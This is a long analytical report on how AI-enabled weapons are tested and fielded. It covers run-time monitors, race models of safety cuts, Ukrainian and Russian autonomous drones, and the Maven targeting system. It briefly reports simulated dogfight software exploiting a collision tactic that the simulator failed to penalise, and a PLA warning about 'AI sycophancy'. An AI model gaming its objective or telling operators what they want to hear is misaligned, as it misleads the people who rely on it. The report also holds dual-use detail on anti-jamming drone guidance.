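Engineers can also restrict what the learned software can do, accepting that they will never fully trust it. In run-time assurance, a monitor repeatedly predicts where the aircraft is heading and calculates how much time and space it needs to recover before reaching a safety limit. When only just enough remains, the monitor switches from the learned software to a simple backup controller, which brings the aircraft back to safety.

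The main advantage is that test results for the monitor can remain valid after an update to the software it watches. Suppose the learned software heads for a forbidden area once in 100 flights, and the monitor fails to stop it once in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the aircraft enters the area once in 100,000 flights. Testers could not measure that rate directly for every new version, but they can test the monitor thousands of times by steering towards the area. Those results still apply to a new version if the tests covered any position or speed it might reach.

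The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the best-known example of this kind of protection, although it monitors a human pilot. Pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn or become disoriented and fly a working aircraft into the ground. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard, then returns control to the pilot.

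The US Air Force began fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters in 2014, after about three decades of research, and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers ranked avoiding a crash third, after doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way. A system that pulled up during a low attack run would be dangerous, and pilots would switch it off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until almost the last moment to pull up, later than most pilots would.

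Auto GCAS works because engineers can define the danger precisely. A map shows where the ground is, and the laws of flight determine how much height a recovery takes. Engineers can also define limits on speed, area or time precisely, so a monitor could enforce the 2023 directive's rule that a weapon must stop or request operator input if it cannot finish an engagement within its intended time and area.

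A simple monitor that prevents attacks on the wrong target is much harder to build. To detect that the learned software had mistaken a bus for a missile launcher, the monitor would have to recognise buses, which is the task engineers needed learned software for. A monitor can check for a friendly radio signal or a protected location, but these checks can also fail, as Patriot's IFF equipment did in 2003.

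### The X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft or let experimental software fly it. DARPA and the Air Force used it to test whether software trained by machine learning could fight another aircraft at close range.

The work began in simulation, where a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five dogfights in August 2020. It often won by flying straight at him and firing, which safety rules forbid in training because of the risk of a collision. Nothing in the simulator discouraged this, since a collision there could not kill anyone. Before flying a real aircraft, the software had to learn to win within those rules.

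Machine-learned software first flew the X-62A in December 2022. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the DARPA programme, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. The team corrected the software and flew again, and by September 2023 it had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finally flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

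The team could work this fast because it did not have to trust the new software completely. Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the software off, though they did not have to during the dogfights. The aircraft's own systems could also disconnect the software if it exceeded set limits. The team had developed the software in simulation first and approached the riskiest manoeuvres gradually.

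The flights are good evidence that engineers can revise learned software quickly and still test it carefully. As with the CORONA satellites, the team learned of each problem immediately and could soon try a fix. But the safeguards were much older than the software. The Air Force had used this F-16 for experimental flight control since the 1990s, so a programme that has to design both a new aircraft and its safeguards would probably move more slowly.

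The flights are weak evidence of reliability. The team changed the software throughout, and even 21 flights of a single version without any problem would support only 90% reliability at 90% confidence. A fielded drone would also have no safety pilots, and would probably fly where its operators could not always reach it by radio. The opponent was identified to the software from the start, so the flights could not show whether the software would have recognised a friendly aircraft.

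## Whether competition lowers testing standards: models, arguments and replies

The X-62A's team had time to test its software carefully because nobody was waiting to use it in combat. A military that expects a rival to field similar software first may decide to test less thoroughly. Researchers have modelled this choice mathematically, and former Pentagon officials disagree about how far real militaries would cut their testing.

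### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They say the model also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. It works as follows:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum called µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
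3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
4. The winner uses its technology, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival, so when *e* is 1, the rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

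Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2 know each other's capabilities, which are 1.5 and 1.3. The weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping all precautions, so it does, and scores 1.3. The stronger team can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead of 0.2. It wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the chance of disaster is about 42%.

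If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the average chance of disaster falls to 33%. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, both take full precautions. Cutting the safety level by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but the added risk of disaster would cancel the gain.

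In this example, knowing a rival's progress raises the risk because even a very capable leader cuts its precautions when it sees one close competitor. Without that knowledge, a capable team is fairly careful, and the risk is high only when both teams are weak.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| µ | Enmity *e* | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Both know both |
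|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer, because a team that can accept its rival's success may stop competing once it sees it is behind. More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the figure in the top row rises from 0% to 60%.

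### Adding luck

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If one of two states has a higher score, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)).

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6, and 98% when it is 20. When *m* is low, luck matters a lot and cutting precautions improves a state's chances very little, so both states are more careful.

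Luck also changes the result about information. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below that. The warning in the 2013 model therefore applies mainly to bitter rivals in a race that a small lead would almost certainly settle.

They also considered races in which both the winner's and the loser's precautions matter. This is closer to an arms race, since both sides usually field weapons. The danger is greater in these races because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

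Enmity in these models includes whatever a state loses by coming second. If Work was right that no single advance in AI would give a lasting edge, a state loses less by coming second and has less reason to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, similarly concludes that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

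The historical evidence for the models is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues match four cases to their predictions, including the missile gap, when American officials hurried because they wrongly thought they were behind. There is only one case for each combination of conditions, so the cases illustrate the predictions but don't test them. Another case is the space race, in which the United States tried to launch a satellite two months after Sputnik and failed. The failed launch harmed nobody outside the programme, whereas a disaster in the model harms everyone.

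Experiments can test the behaviour more directly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a game in which unsafe development was faster and paid better. Players often chose it even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90%, and those who fell behind were more likely to choose it. But the players risked only their winnings, and the game had no testing office for them to overrule.

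### Three arguments about militaries

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021) rejects the term "arms race" for the Pentagon's pursuit of AI. One common definition requires military spending to grow by more than 10% a year, and he cites an estimate that AI research took about 0.7% of the US defence budget in 2020. He thinks the danger is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which can start if a military merely believes that a competitor might field its system first.

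His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. Engineers had planned 103 tests of a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift, but ran only 33 under schedule pressure. In April 2000 this condition caused a crash that killed 19. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

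The V-22 shows that a deadline can lead a military to skip important tests. It is weaker evidence about foreign competition, because the deadline came from the budget and not from a rival aircraft. An arms race might add to this pressure, but the pressure would still exist without one.

Scharre also answers the objection that military bureaucracies are too slow to be reckless. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. A programme can waste years on paperwork and still cut the tests at the end. Militaries also accept more accidents than most employers. Accidents caused almost a third of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020.

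Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, expects accidents even if nobody lowers standards. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he argues that new military technologies are so complex and opaque, and interact in so many ways, that their owners will sometimes lose control of them. A technological lead that may deter enemies doesn't prevent these accidents. Rivals also copy the technology, often with lower safety standards, so a successful offset can increase the number of dangerous systems.

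Danzig doubts that human supervision will help much. According to Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), he warned that by the time a decision reaches the operator, it is probably too late. He wants engineers to design weapons so that failures do less damage, and he wants the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents too. He also says that nobody can reliably estimate the risks, which makes his argument hard to test. His argument is a good reason to limit the damage from failures, but it cannot establish how much extra testing is worth the delay.

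Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, has written about speed in battle as well as speed in fielding. NTI's *Risky Business*, a summary of one of his seminars, reports his view that fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner but can also make it lose sooner. A government that fears a sudden defeat has a reason to hand more decisions to machines. Robert Work raised the same problem in 2016, when he asked how the United States should respond if an opponent's machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

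Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects the danger to depend on how secure a country feels. A nuclear power confident that it could retaliate after a first strike has little reason to automate its warning systems, while one that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has more reason to do so, even if the software is poor. He adds that there is not yet enough evidence to test this.

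### Whether militaries want reliable weapons anyway

Horowitz also gives the main reply to the pessimists, which is that "militaries want their systems to work." A weapon that fails in battle gives a military no advantage, so it has its own reasons to test.

The 2013 model assumes that precautions only slow a team down. Suppose instead that they also improve performance enough to offset half of this slowdown. A team's score is then its capability minus half its safety level, which has the same effect as doubling µ. With *e* = 1 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 42% when both teams know both capabilities, and from 50% to zero when they know neither. The reply that precautions improve performance is therefore a serious one, although the improvement does not always remove the danger.

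How much of the harm falls on the military that fielded the weapon depends on the kind of failure. If a missile does not launch, the side that owns it suffers first, so the military has a strong reason to find the fault. Wrongful action often harms others, as when the US Navy shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed everyone aboard. Preventing wrongful action can also mean missing real targets, which further weakens the incentive to prevent it.

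Before 2003, the Army left known problems with how the Patriot missile system identified friendly aircraft unsolved, even though the military has a reason to prevent friendly fire, since it loses its own people.

The reply is much stronger for nuclear weapons, which are Horowitz's subject, because a mistaken launch could destroy the country responsible and leaders want to control any escalation themselves. Those reasons offer little reassurance about a drone that might mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle.

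Militaries can end up with unreliable weapons despite wanting reliable ones, even when the failure is that the weapon doesn't function. The Navy wanted its Sparrow missiles to work, but most of them failed in combat.

Another reply is that commanders reject weapons they do not trust. Horowitz says that the difficulty of validating AI is already a key obstacle to its adoption by the US military. But commanders' caution protects people only if their trust matches a weapon's reliability. Horowitz describes "hype periods", when users trust a technology more than it deserves, and later "trust gaps", when they trust it too little. The Army's trust in Patriot's automatic mode grew faster than the evidence for it. Political leaders may also pressure reluctant officers to accept a weapon.

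Delay can also lead to deaths. Tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal mistakes, as Horowitz points out, and good software might prevent some of them. If the Air Force had fielded Auto GCAS earlier, it might have saved more pilots. However, this argument only supports fielding software that is better than the people or weapons it replaces, and the service needs tests to know whether it is.

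### Field now or in two years

A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a weapon works 60% of the time, two more years of testing would raise that to 90%, and the service has nothing else that can do the job. If a weapon certain to work would be worth 100 points in a war, the current version is worth 60 and the later one 90.

Suppose first that the service cannot upgrade weapons it has already fielded. Fielding now gains 60 points if war comes within two years, and waiting gains 30 if it comes later. Fielding now is better if war in the next two years is more than half as likely as war in the rest of the weapon's useful life. If the yearly chance of war is small and constant, that condition holds when the useful life ends less than six years from today. So a service with a five-year lead should field now, and one with a twenty-year lead should wait.

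With software, the service may be able to field the weapon now and upgrade every copy in two years. Both plans then lead to the same 90% weapon, so only the next two years matter to the choice. During that time, the early version might do serious harm in peacetime, for example by shooting down an airliner while guarding a base. Suppose the chance of one such incident over the two years is 8%.

| Chance of war within two years | Expected gain from fielding now | Net result if the incident costs 50 points | Net result if it costs 200 points |
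|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | −2.8 | −14.8 |
| 10% | 6 | +2 | −10 |
| 30% | 18 | +14 | +2 |

An incident that started a war could easily cost 200 points, twice what a perfect weapon would be worth in one.

In general, the service should field now if 60 × *q* is greater than *w* × *C*, where *q* is the chance of war within two years, *w* is the chance of a peacetime incident and *C* is the number of points lost in such an incident. The Pentagon's position in 2026 that slowness is the greater risk implies a judgement that *q* is high or that *w* × *C* is low. Nobody can measure *q*, and the people who estimate it are often the same people who are requesting the weapon. Testers can estimate *w*, but only if they have time to run the tests that the service is considering skipping.

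The service could also field the weapon but keep it switched off until war seems close, or until then let it record its decisions without acting on them, as in a staged release. This would keep most of the wartime gain and avoid most of the peacetime risk, but crews would get less practice and some faults would stay hidden.

The calculation treats *q* as fixed, but fielding early might lower *q* by deterring an attack. Early fielding might also lead the rival to hurry and field an unsafe weapon of its own.

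### What Chinese military writers say

This argument depends partly on whether a rival would cut its own tests. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence expected China and Russia to test military AI less rigorously than the United States. Public Chinese writing shows more concern about reliability than that forecast might suggest.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. The writers included officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, defence engineers and academics. Many worried that untrustworthy AI could hit friendly forces, kill civilians or escalate a war. They also complained of problems much like those American testers have: China lacked testing standards, tests were expensive and sometimes dangerous, and nobody could test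 an autonomous weapon in every situation.

The Chinese writers also tended to think that the United States was ahead, while American experts increasingly feared that China was. If both governments believe they are behind, both have the motive that led players in the 2026 experiment to take risks.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from PLA-linked publications between January 2024 and July 2025, and finds a narrower set of worries than Bresnick did. The articles' writers discussed scarce data, weak algorithms, commanders who do not understand AI, and enemy interference, but paid little attention to escalation or to AI acting outside human control. This may not mean that Chinese views have changed, because the two studies used different publications.

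PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, has printed both warnings about AI and calls to adopt it faster. The Week (2025) describes an article that favored having humans plan and AI carry out the plan, partly because opaque software can make errors. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that an April 2026 commentary urged the PLA to integrate AI faster after the technology was used against Iran. Two months later, according to Monexus News' *Beijing's AI anxiety* (2026), another article warned of "AI sycophancy", in which a model's output matches what its operators want to hear.

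*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim 2026) reports a keyword search of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles. The number of articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Total AI coverage grew almost as fast, so the share of AI articles making this point rose only from about 5% to 6%. The number linking AI to data quality rose from 9 to 77.

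These counts show what the PLA allows its newspaper to print, not how it tests weapons. Lim is more interested in the fact that he found no article connecting officers' incentive to exaggerate their units' readiness with the data that military AI would learn from. Officers have that incentive because Xi Jinping, China's leader, has removed most of his top commanders. At the end of 2025, the military issued rules against "fabricated training results". Lim cannot tell whether PLA writers have missed the problem with the data or are not free to mention it.

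Lim thinks software that advises commanders is most at risk because it relies on reports from units, while target recognition software learns mainly from sensor data. But officers who are afraid to report failures could also make an unreliable weapon look ready, and their commanders would then field it even if they wanted weapons that work.

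## 2022 to 2026: AI-enabled weapons in combat and in trials

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows how its AI-enabled weapons would perform in one. Russia and Ukraine have been using early versions of such weapons against each other since 2023. Ukraine fits the usual definition of an offset better than the Third Offset did, because Russia has far more soldiers. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), and the Ukrainians among them broadly agreed that machines should replace soldiers in direct combat. Mykhailo Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, said Ukraine had to field autonomous drones in large numbers quickly or risk defeat, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025).

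### Why jamming created the demand

Many of Ukraine's attack drones are small first-person-view (FPV) quadcopters. The pilot watches video from the drone's camera, steers by radio and crashes the drone into its target, where it explodes. A jammer can stop this by broadcasting noise on the frequencies that carry the video and the commands. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut the link within 200 to 300 metres, just as the pilot is lining up the attack. Ukraine's own jammers sometimes bring down Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and a signal delay of two or three seconds makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit.

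One solution was to connect the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable. Another was to let the drone fly the last stretch alone, which works roughly as follows:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and finds it in the video.
2. The pilot puts a marker on the target and flips a switch.
3. A small computer on the drone follows the marked part of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it.
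4. If the radio link still works, the pilot can correct the aim or take back control. If not, the drone continues alone.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module for this, with a camera and a computer, that costs about $50 to $100.

The pilot has to mark the target before the drone comes within range of the jammer. Early modules from NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, could guide a drone for the last 400 metres, and the fifth version of the software extended this to 2,000 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds and 2,000 metres in 72. Guiding the drone over the longer distance defeats more jammers, but the pilot may be unable to call off the attack for over a minute, even if a civilian car stops beside the target.

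Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a drone like this is semi-autonomous, because a person selects the target. Some newer drones are harder to classify. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot says his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he marked a car roughly, it could adjust the mark to fit. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, says the longer-range Hornet can select its own target even without a connection.

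Ukraine's stated policy is that a person makes every decision to strike. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that in 2025 Ukraine barred its deep-strike drones from choosing targets because they spend so long over Russian cities. By July 2026, however, Fedorov said Ukraine was testing drones in occupied Crimea that select targets themselves.

### What the hit rates mean

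Bondar's interviewees said that guidance in the last stretch of flight raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The other published figures also come from people who make or use the drones. The figure for the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, comes from a sales pamphlet, according to DroneXL (2026). The figure for the HF-1, an early model from the German company Helsing, comes from a sergeant quoted in DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026).

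| Drone | Reported hit rate | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Small FPV drone steered by hand | 10 to 20%, or 30 to 50% with a highly skilled pilot | Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers |
| Drone with last-stretch guidance | 70 to 80% | Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers |
| Bumblebee | Over 70% | The maker's sales pamphlet |
| HF-1 | Over 50% | A senior sergeant in a unit that flew it |

CSIS concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. That matches its figures only if 20% of unguided strikes succeed. The midpoints of its ranges for unguided and guided strikes give a fivefold improvement. For a highly skilled pilot, the improvement is between about 1.4 and 2.7 times, so guidance probably helps beginners most.

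CSIS also reports that one or two guided drones can achieve the same result as eight or nine unguided ones, which is consistent with the hit rates. If each unguided drone has a 15% chance of hitting, nine have a 77% chance of at least one hit, about the same as a single guided drone. But this calculation assumes that each drone's chance is independent, and a jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the next eight. In one attack that The New York Times describes, Russian jammers stopped two ordinary drones before a Bumblebee hit the target building.

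Reported hit rates also depend on which flights people count. Suppose half of all guided drones get close enough to lock on to a target, and 75% of those hit it. A maker could truthfully report a 75% hit rate, while a brigade that counted every launch would report about 38%.

Ukrainian technicians who work with these weapons told The New York Times that the weapons were brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. One manufacturer called the technology "raw" in May 2025 and said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

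The technology has spread quickly since then, which suggests that units find it useful. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that medium-range drones with AI guidance began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly in spring 2026. Ukraine has also used AI-assisted interceptors to hit dozens of Shahed-type attack drones since November 2025, according to Varenikova (2026).

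### Quick revisions and poor first versions

NORDA spent much of 2024 testing a prototype and had reached its fifth software version by the summer of 2025. Developers have to keep revising their software because each side changes its jammers, decoys and camouflage. They train small models on small sets of images, which makes retraining quick. They also sell the guidance separately from the drone, so they can update one without redesigning the other.

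Drones designed outside Ukraine often performed poorly there at first. The American company Skydio built its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and faced little jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, so Russian jammers could easily cut its link. Skydio says it had warned of this weakness. Its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement, the X10D, which can resist jamming and navigate without GPS.

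Shield AI, another American company, had more success by testing its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in two stages. In 2024 it flew the V-BAT at a Ukrainian range against seven powerful jammers running at once. This was an inexpensive way to check for the vulnerability to jamming that had ruined the X2's reputation. The drone then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian forces hit with rockets.

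The record of Helsing's newer drone, the HX-2, is disputed. A German defence ministry presentation obtained by Bloomberg reported that only 25% of the HX-2s tested by a Ukrainian brigade took off successfully, according to BB.LV's *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues* (2026). The problems included a faulty catapult and missing AI components, and Ukraine paused further orders. Helsing called the document "unapproved and unverified" and said Ukraine had ordered more than 1,000 HX-2s, according to The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*.

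The 25% is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If two of eight drones took off, the 80% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 7% to 54%. If 25 of 100 did, it would be 19% to 31%.

DW's reporter later watched a crew near Pokrovsk try to launch an HX-2. The motor failed to start. A second attempt got the drone into the air, but clouds made navigation so difficult that the crew gave up. On its next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front to judge the drone's performance. The company's earlier HF-1 also began badly and improved after users complained, so the HX-2 may improve too. Still, a manufacturer can find a fault like a broken catapult before sending a drone to the front.

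### Russian drones and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Russia introduced a form of automatic targeting on its Lancet-3 drone in 2023. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Lancet lock on to an armoured vehicle, then turn aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. By May 2025 Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in groups of two to six, that could select targets without an operator's approval. That report came from Ukrainian sources, who could examine wreckage but could not observe the drones' software in operation.

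On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ukrainian investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software was to find and attack a propane tank.

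Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that they sent no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage and said that the code on one, which was unencrypted, showed which kinds of object it had been trained to attack. This is strong evidence that the drones flew without a pilot. The evidence about the final moments of the drone that killed three people is weaker, because it comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and the newspaper did not show that drone's wreckage.

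The deaths also do not clearly show software choosing the wrong target. A person had sent the drone to a petrol station. By the Ukrainian account, it failed to fly round a building and exploded before it reached the station's tanks, killing bystanders. A drone that worked perfectly might have killed more people.

Russia has since used autonomously guided drones against Kyiv, most recently on 2 December 2026, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said one program makes a jammed drone keep looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, while another makes it strike anywhere. Designers could instead make a drone disarm itself when it loses its target, but this would abort some attacks. On 3 December a jet-powered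 drone hit a Kyiv shopping centre and killed at least four people, though this does not show that software chose the building.

### Replicator and the drone boats

The United States followed Ukraine's use of drones with a possible war over Taiwan in mind. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to keep pace with China. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported that the funding was uncertain and the details vague. He expected the programme to force decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy.

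The two years ended in August 2025. That month, Jeans reported for Reuters that the Pentagon was still preparing to announce the first systems from the $1 billion programme. This suggests that the programme had fallen well short of delivering thousands of systems, although some may have been delivered before they were announced.

Jeans also described two accidents with the Navy's drone boats. In a test off California in July 2025, a boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, a second boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but rescuers pulled him out.

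A person with direct knowledge of the accidents blamed both software and human error, including communication failures between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. The Army had a similar problem with the Sergeant York, whose proven parts did not work well together. The Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software.

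Trials are meant to find faults before combat, so an accident in one does not necessarily mean the programme is bad. A Pentagon spokesperson called the tests part of a "competitive and iterative approach". But production was again concurrent with testing. BlackSea was already building dozens of boats a month, and the Navy had committed at least $160 million to buying them. Installing new software on boats the Navy already owned would be cheap, but changing their controls or engines would be costly.

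The Navy was also attempting something harder than Ukraine had. Ukraine's successful drone boats cost about $250,000 each, and people steer most of them by remote control. The Navy wanted groups of boats that could operate without human command, for up to a few million dollars each.

### Aircraft and ground robots in 2026

Several countries are building larger uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside fighters. The US Air Force's first two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, made their first flights in August and October 2025. Australia's equivalent, the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, recently used a guided bomb against a ground target for the first time, according to Militarnyi's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drone Uses Guided Bomb Against Ground Target* (2026).

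These are developmental tests. A first flight and a first bomb release show that the aircraft can fly and drop a weapon, but they do not test whether its software can tell one vehicle from another or cope with jamming. If a person chose the target in advance, even a perfect hit shows only how well the bomb and the aircraft performed and provides no evidence about autonomous targeting.

Ground robots are at an even earlier stage because they must handle mud, craters and fallen trees. CSIS reported in March 2025 that Ukrainian companies had barely begun working on autonomous navigation for them. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that by December 2026 Ukraine's 429th Achilles brigade and the manufacturer TENCORE had tried an AI navigation system on a ground robot during a combat mission. One successful mission would support a reliability of only 10% at 90%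 confidence, by the formula for tests without a failure.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

The American air campaign against Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, used AI mainly to help people choose targets. Project Maven, which began as a way to search drone video, had become part of a larger system from the software company Palantir. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than twice the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

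Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. It recommends targets, people approve them, and forces then attack with missiles and bombs that may contain no AI. Errors can occur at any of these stages.

A count of a thousand targets in 24 hours is not enough to judge how carefully people checked them, because the time available for each target depends on how many teams were working. A single team would have had about 86 seconds per target, which leaves little time to do more than approve it, while twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour.

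Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, raised this problem at a congressional hearing in September 2026. Oliverio (2026) quotes her in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person who approves a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Hawley had made much the same criticism of Patriot's crews.

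The published totals measure the campaign's scale but not its error rate. If 1% of the strikes were aimed at invalid targets, there were 130 such strikes, and if 0.1% were, there were 13. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which AI models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. That result is a reason to test Maven, but it is not an estimate of Maven's error rate, because the benchmark dates from early 2025 and tests what a model remembers, while a targeting system works from intelligence that analysts supply.

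A deadly strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, led to questions about the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. Nothing established so far ties the strike to an AI error. Central Command used Maven during the campaign, but that is not enough to show a link, because people also make such mistakes without AI. In 1999 American bombers destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers marked the wrong building. To settle the question for Minab, investigators would need to know who or what proposed the target, what data the proposal relied on, how old that data was, and what the people who approved the strike saw.

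*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes on Iran but did not bring strategic success. Producing targets faster is useful only if the targets are correct and destroying them helps win the war.

### How far combat can replace testing

Combat exposes weapons to conditions that a test range can only imitate. The X2 drone had met its written requirements, but Russian jammers immediately exposed its weakness to jamming. Combat also provides fast feedback. Helsing's engineers share a support chat with the soldiers who fly the company's drones, whereas inspectors took years to discover that the safety device in the W47 warhead was sticking.

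Combat can provide good statistics on a cheap drone that either hits a tank or misses. A brigade could randomly choose 20 of 40 drones to fly with the guidance on, fly the rest with it off, and record every launch. At the hit rates in the CSIS study, the guided drones would score about 15 hits and the others about three. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a large difference.

Ordinary combat records are much worse, because an attack drone destroys itself and the crew may never learn what it hit if jamming cuts its video. If a unit launches 100 drones and records 30 hits, 40 misses and 30 unknown results, the true hit rate could be anything from 30% to 60%. If the unit leaves out the unknown results, it will report 43%.

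Military units also choose which results to publish. The journalists quoted by Modern Ghana examined 13 videos of Hornet strikes that Ukrainian units had posted, and nine showed attacks more than 80 kilometres behind the front. The videos are good evidence that the drone can fly that far and hit something, but not of how often it does, because units have little reason to post failed flights.

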